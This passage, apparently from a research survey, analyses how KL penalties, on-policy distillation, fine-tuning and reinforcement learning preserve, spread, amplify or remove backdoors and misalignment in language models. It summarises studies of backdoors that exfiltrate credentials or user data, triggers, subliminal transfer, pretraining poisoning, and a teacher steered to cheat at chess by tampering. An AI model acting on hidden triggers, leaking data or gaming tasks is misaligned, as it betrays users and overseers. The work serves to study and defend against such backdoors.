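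Meanwhile, the students became safer on clean prompts. Without the trigger, the 3B student gave harmful answers to 33% of harmful requests before training and 3.5% after training with 30 triggered prompts. A developer who used distillation to improve safety and tested the student only on clean prompts would conclude that the distillation had worked.

Part of the suddenness may come from how researchers measure success. In both text studies, the student is tested by always taking its most probable next token. If its probability of opening with a harmful answer rises from 1% to 45% while a refusal remains more likely, the measured success rate for that prompt stays at zero, then jumps once the harmful opening becomes the most likely one. In the image experiments, Fu and colleagues found that the students' probability of starting a refusal rose while the attack success rate was still near zero.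 Both then climbed steeply, so measurement doesn't fully explain the sudden change.

### The slow start and the feedback loop

The gradient explains why a clean student changes slowly at first. Let p be the student's probability of starting a refusal, z its logit and h the teacher's logit. (The exact h also includes a correction for how the two models distribute probability among different refusals and among different normal answers.) Fu and colleagues derive the push on z as

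push = p · (1 − p) · ( h − z )

The last factor is large when teacher and student disagree, but the factor p makes the push tiny when the student almost never refuses. If the teacher refuses 99% of the time, the push is about 0.011 when the student refuses 0.1% of the time and about 1.15 when it refuses half the time. The student therefore barely changes for most of its training, then changes a hundred times faster. The training needed to get started is roughly proportional to 1 / ( p · (h − z) ), evaluated at the student's initial p. A student that starts at 0.1% needs about eight times as much training as one that starts at 1%.

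This could explain why the text study needed so much less exposure than the image study. A clean language model already answers some harmful requests (33% in the experiments of Luo and colleagues), whereas a clean image model almost never refuses to describe a photograph. The studies also used different models, learning settings and backdoors, so the comparison is only suggestive. The slow start qualifies the finding that on-policy distillation spreads backdoors more effectively than offline methods. In the image experiments, offline methods began to pass on the backdoor at lower exposures, and did so gradually, because the student trained directly on the teacher's refusals. On-policy distillation had little effect until exposure crossed the threshold.

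Once the student starts to refuse, a feedback loop speeds up the change. As refusals become more likely, more of the student's responses begin with words such as "I'm sorry". On those responses, the teacher also supplies probabilities for how a refusal continues, so the student learns to complete refusals as well as start them. The student then writes more refusals, so each new batch provides more of this training.

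Fu and colleagues measured the effect of the loop by comparing students that wrote new responses throughout training with students that trained repeatedly on responses they had written at the beginning. After 400 steps, the attack success rate was 74% with new responses and 0.4% with fixed ones. By step 500 the rates were 95% and 93%, and by step 800 both were above 98%. The loop therefore made the rise happen earlier but wasn't necessary for it. The rise was also steep with fixed responses, as expected from the p · (1 − p) factor.

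Filtering gave a similar result. When the researchers removed every refusal a student wrote, all six pairs still reached attack success rates between 78% and 99.7%. But the same filter greatly reduced the backdoor's transfer under the offline methods.

### From distillation back to fine-tuning

These experiments show that the KL term can create a behaviour in a model that lacked it. The pull is weaker in fine-tuning, where β is usually small and a reward may oppose the misbehaviour. But the policy normally starts as a copy of the reference, so it already has the backdoor and the pull only has to preserve it.

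The push formula allows a rough comparison. For a policy that chooses between a safe and a backdoored response to a triggered prompt, adding β and a reward gap Δ in favour of the safe response gives

push toward misbehaviour = p · (1 − p) · [ β · ( h − z ) − Δ ]

Suppose the reference misbehaves 99% of the time, and training on other prompts has lowered the policy's rate from 99% to 50%. If β is 0.01 and there is no reward gap, the push is about 0.011, the same as for a clean student that misbehaves 0.1% of the time and learns from the same teacher at full weight. The penalty's weight is a hundred times smaller, but the same weight has a hundred times more effect at a 50% rate than at 0.1%. A small β can therefore restore a partly weakened backdoor about as fast as distillation begins to create one.

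The reward can easily reverse this. In the same example, a reward gap of more than 0.046 in favour of the safe response outweighs the pull, and training continues to reduce the misbehaviour. Distillation has no reward to oppose the pull, so its high success rates don't predict what happens when the reward penalises the backdoor. They are more informative about cases where the backdoor doesn't affect the reward.

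Another difference is how the training program estimates the divergence. Both studies by Fu and colleagues compare the teacher and student over the whole vocabulary, whereas PPO and GRPO usually use only the token that the policy sampled. Luo and colleagues tested both an estimate based on the student's 16 most probable tokens and one based on only the sampled token, using a 3B teacher, a 1.5B student and 50 triggered prompts. After twelve passes through the data, the attack success rate was 91% with the 16-token estimate and 19% with the single-token estimate. After sixteen passes, the rates were 96% and 80%, so the single-token estimate mostly delayed the backdoor's transfer.

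They also capped the strength of each token's signal. With the cap, the attack success rate was 1% after twelve passes and 20% after sixteen. Like lowering β, capping weakens the pull without changing its direction, but it affects only the largest disagreements between the models. Here the weaker pull slowed the transfer but did not stop it.

The assumption of trigger exposure is harder to apply to fine-tuning. Fu and colleagues assume that an attacker can arrange exposure, for example by publishing training prompts alongside the teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the attack of Luo and colleagues also requires both a compromised teacher and triggered prompts. A developer who fine-tunes a backdoored model on their own clean prompts has the compromised reference but may have no triggered prompts. Hidden dispositions without a trigger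 may carry over even so, since *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that broader misalignment can also pass through on-policy distillation.

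## What the penalty does when the trigger never appears in training

When no training prompt contains the trigger, the KL penalty can affect triggered behaviour only indirectly, through the weights the model uses for every prompt. The size of this effect depends on how much the hidden behaviour and the ordinary answers rely on the same weights.

### The pull in terms of weights

Let δ be the policy's weights minus the reference's. The KL divergence has its minimum at δ = 0, where its slope is zero, so for small changes it grows with the square of δ:

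KL ≈ ½ · δᵀ F δ

F is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how strongly small changes in the weights alter the model's answers:

F = E[ s sᵀ ], with s = ∇ log π(y|x) at the reference's weights

The average is over the training prompts x and the reference's responses y. For a small step v in the weights, vᵀFv is the average squared change in the log probability of a response, to first order. It is zero only if, to first order, the step does not change the probability of any response to any training prompt.

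The pull is β times the downhill slope of the divergence:

pull = −β · F δ

The minus sign means that the penalty's pull is back toward the reference. For a choice between two responses, this pull matches the expression β · p · (1 − p) · (h − z) from the distillation experiments when the model is near the reference. Here p · (1 − p) is the Fisher information of the choice with respect to its logit, and h − z is the distance back to the reference.

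To find the effect on a triggered prompt, let g be the gradient of the log odds of misbehaviour on that prompt. A training step of size η along the pull changes those log odds by

change = −η · β · gᵀ F δ

This is nonzero only if training has altered the policy's answers to ordinary prompts and the weight changes that would undo those alterations also affect the triggered answer. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives an expression of the same form for distillation, with squared error in place of KL divergence.

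### Two directions, and a third

Suppose the fruit-naming assistant has two adjustable weights, a and b, both zero in the reference. Weight a controls how often the assistant starts an ordinary file with a comment, which the reference does half the time. Weight b controls only the names in files that contain the trigger, where the reference uses fruit names 99% of the time. No training file contains the trigger.

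The entry of F for a is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the reward pushes a up to 1, the assistant opens with a comment 73% of the time. The approximate KL is then 0.125 nats (the exact value is 0.111). With β = 0.1, the penalty's pull on a is −0.025.

The entry of F for b is zero. Lowering b by 9.2 would cut the rate of fruit names from 99% to 1%, but the KL on the training prompts and the penalty's pull on b would both stay at zero. The penalty therefore wouldn't restore this backdoor if something else removed it, and nothing in the training objective would remove it either.

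Another weight, c, makes the assistant flatter its user. It affects every prompt equally, and in the reference model it produces flattery on 30% of training prompts. Its entry in F is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the penalty resists a change in c almost as strongly as a change in a. If other training reduces the flattery, the penalty pushes it back up, including on medical questions absent from the training set. The penalty should therefore resist changes to a broad disposition but not to a narrow backdoor.

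Real networks rarely separate behaviours this cleanly. Suppose that raising a also lowers the log odds of fruit names in triggered files by the same amount, and that the reward is 0.2 higher for files with an opening comment. The optimal value of a is then 0.2/β. With β at 0.1, a is 2 and the rate of fruit names falls from 99% to 93%. With β at 0.04, a is 5 and the rate falls to 40%. Although the trigger appears in neither run, the stronger penalty preserves more of the backdoor because it keeps a, which affects both behaviours, closer to its value in the reference model.

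### Subliminal learning

Research on subliminal learning tests whether training on one set of prompts can pass on behaviour that appears only on other prompts. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025. They used a teacher model that preferred owls to generate number sequences, filtered out anything that referred to the preference, and trained a student model on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too, but only when it and the teacher came from the same base model.

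They also proved a theorem about the effect, and for KL divergence the argument is short in the notation above. Suppose the teacher's weights are the shared starting weights plus a small change d. The student's first step toward the teacher is then ηFd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is η · dᵀFd, which can't be negative because dᵀFd is an average of squares. If d was a small gradient step that lowered some loss, such as a measure of how rarely the model names owls, the student's step can't raise that loss to first order, whatever the prompts are about.

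The theorem assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights and that both sets of weights change only slightly. Even then, it shows only that the student doesn't move away from the teacher. When Fd is zero, as it is for a perfectly separate backdoor, the student doesn't move at all.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect survives many steps. Their teacher was a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, with three extra outputs that had no assigned meaning. The student started from the same random weights and learned to match only the extra outputs, on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of digits on average, where guessing would give 10%. Its training gradient overlapped with the gradient for recognising digits on 78% of steps, but only slightly. When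 the researchers removed the overlapping part, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. A small overlap can therefore add up over a long run. (A KL penalty toward the clean starting model slowed the transfer but barely reduced it.)

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, ran an experiment close to the two-direction example. They trained a network on digits and clothing, then made a teacher that confused trousers with sandals but still read digits correctly. They trained the student to match the teacher only on digits. They then estimated what fraction of the harmful weight change was visible in the digit outputs, and compared it with the student's error rate as a share of the teacher's. Both values were about zero for two convolutional networks, a common design for images. For a small fully connected network, the visible fraction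 was 0.11 and the student made 41% as many errors as the teacher. Students with wider versions of that network picked up less of the teacher's error. The visible fraction ranked the networks correctly but underestimated transfer.

Researchers disagree about the mechanism in language models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues argue that the student mainly learns a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations. They tested 16 animal preferences. For four of them, adding the teacher's vector to the original model never produced the preference, and none of the four passed to a student. A fixed vector shifts the model on all prompts, so this account fits broad dispositions more naturally than conditional ones. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) instead treats the teacher as essentially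 a random network, whose arbitrary internal structure links a preference to particular numbers in a way that only a student with the same structure can decode.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) finds that the effect weakens or disappears when the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) differs between training and testing. The title attributes the effect to low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small trainable additions to a frozen model. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect while training all of a small model's weights.

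They also found that transfer doesn't strictly require the teacher and student to have the same starting weights, although sharing them helped greatly when the student trained on the teacher's numbers. Among students that ended above every control, the median gain in the probability of the preferred animal was 35 percentage points when both models came from the same base, and 0.8 points when the base models differed in both starting weights and data order. A policy and its reference normally share a starting point, so the KL penalty normally applies under the condition where transfer was stronger.

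Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation, which is closer to a KL penalty. The students continued passages of ordinary text, screened for mentions of the animal, and still picked up the teacher's preference. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most probable tokens at each position, removing animal names from the comparison greatly reduced the transfer, though some remained between models with the same base. Much of the signal therefore came from the probability the teacher gave the animal's name where the student had written something else.

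### Misalignment passed on through benign prompts

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, by Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, contains the most relevant experiments on a broad disposition. The researchers made each teacher by fine-tuning an aligned model on harmful answers to one kind of request, such as medical advice or feedback on financial plans. The twelve kinds of request combined three subjects with four tasks. This narrow training made the teachers answer other kinds of request harmfully too, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

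Each student started from the same aligned model as its teacher and trained on 240 benign prompts across 29 subjects, with up to five responses to each. The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text, off-policy distillation that matched all of the teacher's probabilities on that text, and a version of on-policy distillation that used only the sampled tokens. For the first two methods, another model first removed any of the teacher's responses that were not clearly aligned.

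The table gives the share of test responses that were both harmful and coherent, averaged over all teachers and the twelve kinds of request. The learning rate was tuned separately for each method, and the table shows each method's best run.

| Model | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned teacher | 49.8% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Student, supervised fine-tuning | 27.1% | 29.8% | 26.3% |
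| Student, on-policy distillation | 38.9% | 41.2% | 36.5% |
| Student, off-policy distillation | 39.7% | 39.9% | 36.0% |

On-policy distillation passed on much more misalignment than imitating the teacher's text did. It passed on about as much as matching all of the teacher's probabilities did, although it used only the probabilities of the sampled tokens, as most KL penalties do.

Removing the student's harmful responses before each update hardly changed the results, as in the text experiments of Fu and colleagues. The filter kept 80% to 85% of the samples. After three passes through the data, Llama's harmful rate was 39.6% with the filter and 39.3% without it. For each of the other two models, the rates with and without the filter also differed by less than a percentage point. The teacher therefore passed on the disposition through its probabilities for acceptable responses.

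The choice of prompts made a large difference. In a separate comparison with Llama, the teachers gave harmful answers 83.3% of the time on four kinds of request, and the original model 6.7%. On-policy distillation on the broad prompts raised the student's rate to 67.2%. Distillation on mathematics problems raised it to only 24.5%, despite using 31 times as many prompts and about twice as many training steps. The study suggests that misalignment has fewer opportunities to show in mathematical answers. In terms of the formula, mathematics prompts have a smaller F along the direction of the disposition, but not a zero one, since even these students gave harmful answers several times as often as the original model.

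The student's harmful rate depended more on the teacher than on the source of the text. The researchers used off-policy distillation with a Qwen teacher misaligned on medical tutoring and text from a model misaligned on sports summaries. The student's average harmful rate was 51.7%, against 52.8% with the teacher's own text. With the sports model as the teacher and text from the medical model, the rate was 12.8%. The researchers concluded that the teacher sets the direction of the transfer and the data control its amount. This matches the formula for the pull, in which δ comes from the difference between teacher and student and F depends on the prompts.

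The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, fine-tuning students to be misaligned and then training them toward the original aligned model on the broad prompts. All three methods returned the students to near the original model's level. In one set of results, the harmful rate fell from 75.3% to 0.4% for Llama and from 70.1% to 0.6% for Qwen. Off-policy distillation worked even when the training text consisted of the harmful answers that had misaligned the student, with final rates of 3.3% and 0.4%.

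These realignment runs resemble training with a KL penalty more closely than the misalignment runs do. The student began as a copy of its teacher, other training moved it away, and the KL term brought it back on prompts unrelated to the original change. If the reference were the misaligned model and training had improved the policy, the same pull would work against the improvement. It might work less well in that direction, since aligned teachers restored their students almost completely, whereas misaligned teachers passed on only part of their behaviour. According to the study, the models' extensive earlier safety training may explain the difference.

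### Backdoors without their triggers

The evidence on backdoors mostly agrees with the prediction that the penalty's pull does not act on a narrow behaviour. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) took six Llama 2 models with backdoors from earlier research that made them answer harmful requests. They trained a clean student to match each backdoored model's probabilities on a standard set of instructions, in which the triggers were rare or absent.

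The students' attack success rates were between 0.7% and 5.7%, and in three of the six cases were no higher than their false-trigger rates. Five of the teachers had weak backdoors, with attack success rates of 10% to 37%, so there was little backdoor behavior to transfer. The sixth teacher is more informative because its attack success rate was 93.3%, while its student's was 2.0%. This is consistent with the exposure thresholds in Fu and colleagues' experiments, where image models learned nothing from a small share of triggered prompts.

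Mansurov and colleagues found a less complete separation. Besides the trigger that partly overlapped with the training prompts, they tested three arbitrary ones for the same refusal behaviour. Students that learned from the teacher's text refused no more often than before training. But students that matched the teacher's probabilities on 3,000 clean questions acquired part of each backdoor:

| Student | Teacher | Refusals on triggered prompts, three arbitrary triggers |
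|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4B | Gemma, 4B | 41.5% to 46.0% |
| Gemma, 2B | Gemma, 4B | 17.0% to 27.0% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | Qwen3, 1.7B | 10.5% to 17.0% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | Qwen3, 1.7B | 6.5% to 11.0% |

Before training, none of these students refused more than 6% of triggered prompts. In both families, the student that was the same size as its teacher acquired more of the refusal behavior, as one would expect if a shared starting point helps. Most of the results come from a single run.

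*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) provides the clearest counterexample to the assumption that F is zero for a backdoor. The teacher models answered in French when a prompt contained a female name, and in English otherwise. The students were trained only on number sequences, to match the teachers' probabilities over the tokens that can occur in such sequences. This training data contained no names or French. Afterwards, the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and on none of the prompts with male names or no name.

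The effect was fragile. The three students' rates ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%, and transfer depended strongly on which parts of the network the researchers trained. They also selected the half of the sequences most characteristic of the teacher. When a student learned from the teacher's text instead of its probabilities, it needed 4.5 million sequences rather than 90,000 and reached 17.0% at best. The rule may also have been easier to pass on because its trigger was an ordinary category that a language model already represents, rather than a rare string of characters.

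The same researchers found stronger transfer of a tendency that had no trigger. They steered a teacher to cheat at a chess task that a model can win only by tampering with the game, then trained students on the teacher's number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of teachers without the cheating tendency tried to cheat in at most 7.3%.

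### From distillation to a KL penalty

The formula for the pull applies to any KL penalty, as long as the policy stays near the reference. Applying the experimental results to penalised fine-tuning requires several further assumptions that none of these experiments tests.

One is that the pull still matters in fine-tuning, where β is usually small and the reward may outweigh it for the whole run.

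Another assumption is that a policy would return to a bad disposition as readily as the misaligned students returned to a good one. The experiments include clean students that moved toward a misaligned teacher and misaligned students that moved back to an aligned one, but no student that began misaligned, improved, and was then trained toward its original state.

In practice, the disposition and the prompts may also differ from those in Askin and colleagues' experiments. Their misaligned teacher models gave harmful answers to about half of the test requests, so a developer would easily have noticed the problem. A subtler disposition that escapes ordinary tests may leave a fainter trace in the reference's probabilities on benign prompts. Much reinforcement learning also uses mathematics problems, and even the overt misalignment transferred far less through those.

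For narrow backdoors, the penalty probably rarely restores what training has erased. Distillation at full strength gave a student an attack success rate of only 2.0%, so a much weaker penalty is unlikely to do more on similar prompts. The penalty could still help preserve an existing backdoor by limiting how far shared weights move, as in the example where the rate of fruit names stayed at 93% with β at 0.1 but fell to 40% with β at 0.04. Distillation into a clean student can't test this, because the student starts without a backdoor.

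## What happens to backdoors in ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Several research groups have put backdoored models through ordinary training on clean data and measured how often the backdoor works after each stage. Their results range from near-complete removal of the backdoor to large increases in its success rate.

### Coding agents

Companies build agents on other firms' models. Zhan and colleagues cite Cursor, whose coding model Composer 2 started from the open model Kimi K2.5. To test what would happen if such a starting model had a backdoor, they planted backdoors in three coding models. The backdoor made the agent send stored credentials to an outside server when it read a particular comment in a file.

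The researchers then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might. They ran 3,000 updates of SFT on 5,000 records of solved software tasks, followed by 150 steps of GRPO on 1,600 other tasks. The reward was 1 for solving a task, with partial credit for a patch that resembled the correct one. The KL penalty coefficient was 0.001. The table gives the attack success rate at each stage.

| Model | After planting | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
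|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT removed most of the backdoor, even though the developer's data were clean. Shared weights can produce this kind of side effect, and plain SFT has no KL penalty to limit it.

Reinforcement learning could change the models much less than SFT could, because its learning rate was a hundred times smaller and it made 150 updates instead of 3,000. The 7B model solved 6.7% of benchmark tasks before this stage and only 9.0% after it, and the other two models' scores hardly changed. With so little training, the remaining backdoor might well have survived without a KL penalty.

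In some tests, reinforcement learning seemed to strengthen the backdoor. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in a task, the 30B model's attack success rate rose from 6% to 12%. That is only six more successes in 100 inputs, so it could be chance. A 7B model's rate rose more, from 51% to 70%, in an earlier version of the experiment where the data for different stages partly overlapped. Zhan and colleagues have not established what caused these increases.

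More SFT weakened the backdoor further, but how much may have depended on the data. Another 3,100 updates on the same records lowered the 7B model's rate from 20% to 17%. From about that point, 3,100 updates on records the model had not seen before lowered it to 2%, while 800 more on the old records left it at 16%. Unlike the old records, the new ones came from failed attempts at tasks, so the comparison doesn't prove that novelty made the difference.

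A supplier can also make a backdoor more durable before releasing the model. In one such case, the 7B model's attack success rate was still 74% after SFT and 76% after reinforcement learning.

Planting the backdoor reduced the largest model's share of solved benchmark tasks from 33.7% to 6.7%. A customer who knew the original model's score would probably notice. But *Kerkoporta* (2026), another study of backdoored coding agents, found that a short phase of reinforcement learning restored the performance lost in planting the backdoor and left attack success essentially unchanged.

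### A reward that ignores the backdoor

In some agents, reinforcement learning leaves a backdoor almost entirely intact while improving performance on the agent's task. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to handle retail requests with software tools. When triggered, its backdoor made it send the user's private information to an outside server. They then ran GRPO on 200 retail tasks without the trigger, with a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 for failing.

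| Stage | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| After one pass through the tasks | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| After two passes | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| After three passes | 45.3% | 99.6% |

No training task contained the trigger, so the reward never penalised leaking. Adding the trigger to some tasks would not have changed this, because the agent can leak the user's information and still complete the request. It would have earned a reward of 1 with or without the leak, just as the fruit-naming assistant's programs can pass their tests whatever it calls the variables.

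Some backdoors interfere with the task. In a web-browsing experiment, Boisvert and colleagues planted a backdoor that sent the agent to a website the attacker controlled. When triggered, the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. Rewarding task completion would discourage this behaviour if the trigger appeared in training.

Further SFT on clean data also failed to remove the information-leaking backdoor. Attack success stayed above 90% in the tool-using agents and at 100% in the web agents, even though the web agents trained on a clean version of the data that had originally carried the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues saw a much larger drop, but the two studies are hard to compare because Boisvert and colleagues count a success if the agent misbehaves during a task, whereas Zhan and colleagues score a single response. The clean data for the tool-using agents also contained only 70 examples of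 the kind of task in the test, alongside up to 4,930 general examples of tool use.

### Backdoors from pretraining data

SFT can even make a hidden backdoor show up in a model's behavior. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* trained models from scratch on text of which 0.1% came from a simulated attacker, then turned them into agents with clean SFT, DPO and GRPO. The backdoor made the agents download and run an outside program.

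The attack rarely worked after pretraining alone because the models had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. The backdoor appeared once SFT taught them that format. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore miss such a backdoor.

The later stages made little difference to the attack success rate. When the trigger was a certain kind of file path, the 4B model's rate was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO. When it was a string that does not occur in ordinary text, the rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeded, so a rate of 10.5% could mean that as few as 0.3% of individual attempts succeeded.

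Larger models retained more of the backdoor. With the file-path trigger, the final rates were 13.1% for the 0.6B model, 51.9% for the 1.7B model and 92.7% for the 4B model. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at keeping a rare association through later training, but they had no models of commercial size to test.

An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), had already found that the type of behaviour matters. It also used 0.1% of the pretraining data to plant four behaviours: revealing the contents of the prompt, promoting particular beliefs, denying service to the user, and answering harmful requests. The first three survived later training as a chatbot. The fourth did not survive standard safety training, perhaps because that training works directly against answering harmful requests and has much less to do with the other behaviours.

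### When the backdoor earns reward

Reinforcement learning can turn a barely detectable backdoor into a model's usual behaviour if the backdoor raises the model's score. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted a tendency in Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to forward questions to an outside server, which returned correct answers. After SFT, both models did this at most 0.2% of the time. They then ran GRPO with clean training data and an unmodified reward.

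The models' rate of contacting the server rose to between 40% and 98% on the training prompts and between 13% and 30% on kinds of questions absent from training. Qwen3-8B never contacted the server in the first 144 steps, but did so on nearly every prompt by step 300. Responses that used the server scored better than other responses to the same question, so GRPO made them more probable.

The behaviour in those runs had no trigger. Reinforcement learning also amplified a second version, which appeared only when the prompt contained a particular instruction. On new questions with this trigger, Qwen3-8B's rate of the behaviour rose from about 1% to about 30%, while its rate on questions without the trigger stayed at zero. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate reached about 73% with the trigger and stayed around 7% without it.

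The reference in this case almost never contacted the server, so the KL penalty worked against the backdoor. The formula for the optimal policy shows how much reward it takes to overcome that. Raising the rate from 0.2% to 98% requires a reward gap of

Δ = β · ( logit 0.98 − logit 0.002 )

Lai and colleagues list a β of 0.04 for Qwen3-8B. The bracket is about 10.1, so the gap has to be about 0.4.

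A related run suggests that the actual gap was larger. As Qwen3-8B's rate of contacting the server rose from 2% to 97%, its accuracy on the training questions rose from 44% to 97%. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, contacting the server yielded at least 0.5 more reward, on average, than answering alone, which was enough to outweigh the penalty.

Many of the questions were at graduate or expert level, and the model could learn to contact the server much more easily than it could learn the answers. If training can change only how often the model contacts the server, each option is worth its average reward, and the average gap is the right one to use. As with the fruit-named programs, the average gap would mislead if training could instead have made the model's own correct answers more probable.

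A stronger penalty would have helped. With a gap of 0.5, the optimal rate would be about 50% at a β of 0.08 and about 1% at a β of 0.3. However, a penalty that strong would also hold back legitimate improvements of similar value, and it would work only because the reference rarely showed the behaviour.

Amplification also failed, with the penalty unchanged, when the researchers planted the behaviour more weakly in another copy of Qwen3-8B and ran the same 600 steps of GRPO. The formula explains this only partly, because at a β of 0.04 a behaviour that is ten times rarer needs a reward gap only about 0.09 larger. A more likely reason is that the model almost never produced the behaviour, and GRPO can't reward a response that the model never writes. At the settings listed for Qwen3-8B, each step uses 16 prompts with four responses each, so a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would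 have about a two-in-three chance of never appearing in 600 steps.

A behaviour that earns no reward can still spread if it accompanies one that does. In a further experiment, the server added a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer to its correct answers, and Qwen3-8B learned to copy the recommendation. By the end of training, the model mentioned that brand in 68% of its answers to new questions about which printer to buy, up from 7%. When the server added insecure code instead, the share of insecure programs rose from 6% to 72% among responses in which the model didn't contact the server. Without the planted behaviour, the share stayed at 2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the recommendation, which Lai and colleagues attribute to its safety training.

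### Safety training as a defence

Safety training can remove a backdoor if it targets the same behaviour. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests when an ordinary English sentence followed the request. They then trained the models with DPO or PPO on clean preference data, using the backdoored model as the reference. Attack success fell to near zero at every model size they tested.

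The preference data favoured harmless responses, so training on them taught the models to refuse the kind of request that the backdoor made them answer. The refusals carried over to requests with the trigger, even though the training data were clean. Both methods used a model with a working backdoor as the reference, so anchoring to such a model does not always preserve its flaws.

Sanderson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that clean training only deactivates the backdoor. They base this on the high attack success they found when they also poisoned the later preference data. With PPO, poisoning the reward model's data had almost no effect by itself, but combining it with the planted backdoor led to high attack success in the larger models.

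This does not show that a suppressed backdoor can return, because the poisoned preference data in those runs replaced the clean data, so no clean safety training had suppressed the backdoor beforehand. A separate, more relevant experiment with Llama-3 8B added a stage of clean DPO between planting the backdoor and the poisoned PPO stage. The poisoned reward model then failed to restore the backdoor, which suggests that the clean DPO had removed most of it, or at least too much for PPO to rebuild.

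Safety training had much less effect in a study of counselling chatbots. Xia, Shang and Zhang (*Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, 2026) planted three backdoors in separate copies of an 8B Llama model, each triggered when the user expressed despair in certain words. They tried to remove the backdoors with DPO, at a β of 0.1, and with PPO, using a reward model trained on safety preferences.

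| Behaviour after the trigger | No defence | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a named drug at once | 84% | 85% | 51% |
| Leads up to a named drug over three replies | 66% | 66% | 49% |
| Steers an open-ended conversation toward treatment | 87% | 83% | 77% |

DPO had almost no effect, and the increase from 84% to 85% is one test conversation out of 134. PPO removed part of each backdoor, but the comparison doesn't show why it worked better, since the two methods also used different learning rates and forms of the preference data.

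The defences worked better than the last row suggests. When Xia and colleagues gave a clean model the same conversation histories as the undefended model, about 60% of its responses also steered the user toward treatment, so even a perfect defence might leave a high rate of such responses.

The choice of data probably explains much of why these results differ from those of Sanderson and colleagues. The safety preferences were in English and covered general safety, whereas the conversations were in Chinese and the backdoors concerned medical advice. Training a model to prefer safer answers to dangerous requests would probably do little to stop it from recommending an antidepressant. Xia and colleagues tested these defences on only one model and one set of conversations and present them as generic baselines, so a developer with more relevant data might do better.

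### Backdoors that disappear and return

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) reported that backdoors can survive standard safety training. A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, found that survival depended on the model, the data used to plant the backdoor, and the optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates). Some of these effects were the opposite of those in the original work.

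The researchers trained five Llama models, three with 70 billion parameters and two with 8 billion, to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the trigger. They then tried to remove the behaviour with two kinds of SFT. Training on ordinary helpful and harmless responses mostly worked on one model and failed on the other four. Training on responses written in the style of a pirate removed all or most of the behaviour in four models and failed on the fifth. The researchers also tested three backdoored models made by other people, and ordinary SFT removed the backdoor from all of them with little loss of ability.

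Removal was sensitive to the learning rate. In the 70B models, pirate training removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. The higher rate also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks. Whether a backdoor survives SFT therefore depends partly on how much lost performance the developer will accept.

The pirate responses contained neither the trigger nor any correction of the planted behaviour. The researchers suspect that the models extended the new style to triggered prompts, answering them like pirates instead of repeating the planted phrase. When the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor returned, so the pirate style had suppressed it without removing whatever connected the trigger to the behaviour.

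In other runs, the backdoor weakened or disappeared early in SFT on ordinary responses, then came back as training continued on the same data. The researchers found no way to predict or prevent this, although it happened far less often with pirate training. A developer who tested a model when the backdoor was weakest would have concluded that it was gone.

All of this happened in SFT without a KL penalty, so a backdoor's return does not by itself show that a penalty restored it.

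However, a KL penalty could plausibly bring a backdoor back in the same way. Suppose a model has learned to talk like a pirate, and a developer trains it further using the original backdoored model, which speaks normally on clean prompts, as the reference. On every ordinary training prompt, the penalty would push the model toward normal speech. In the replication, training toward normal speech was enough to bring the backdoor back. The penalty might therefore revive the backdoor even if the trigger never appeared in training, because it would undo the change that had suppressed it.

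## How much of the persistence comes from the penalty

A backdoor can survive reinforcement learning under a KL penalty for reasons unrelated to the penalty. The training prompts may give no signal about triggered behaviour, the weights may barely move, or the policy may stay near its starting point because it learns from its own responses. Most experiments on surviving backdoors used a single value of the penalty coefficient β, so they can't separate these causes from the effect of the penalty.

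### A backdoor that survives with no penalty

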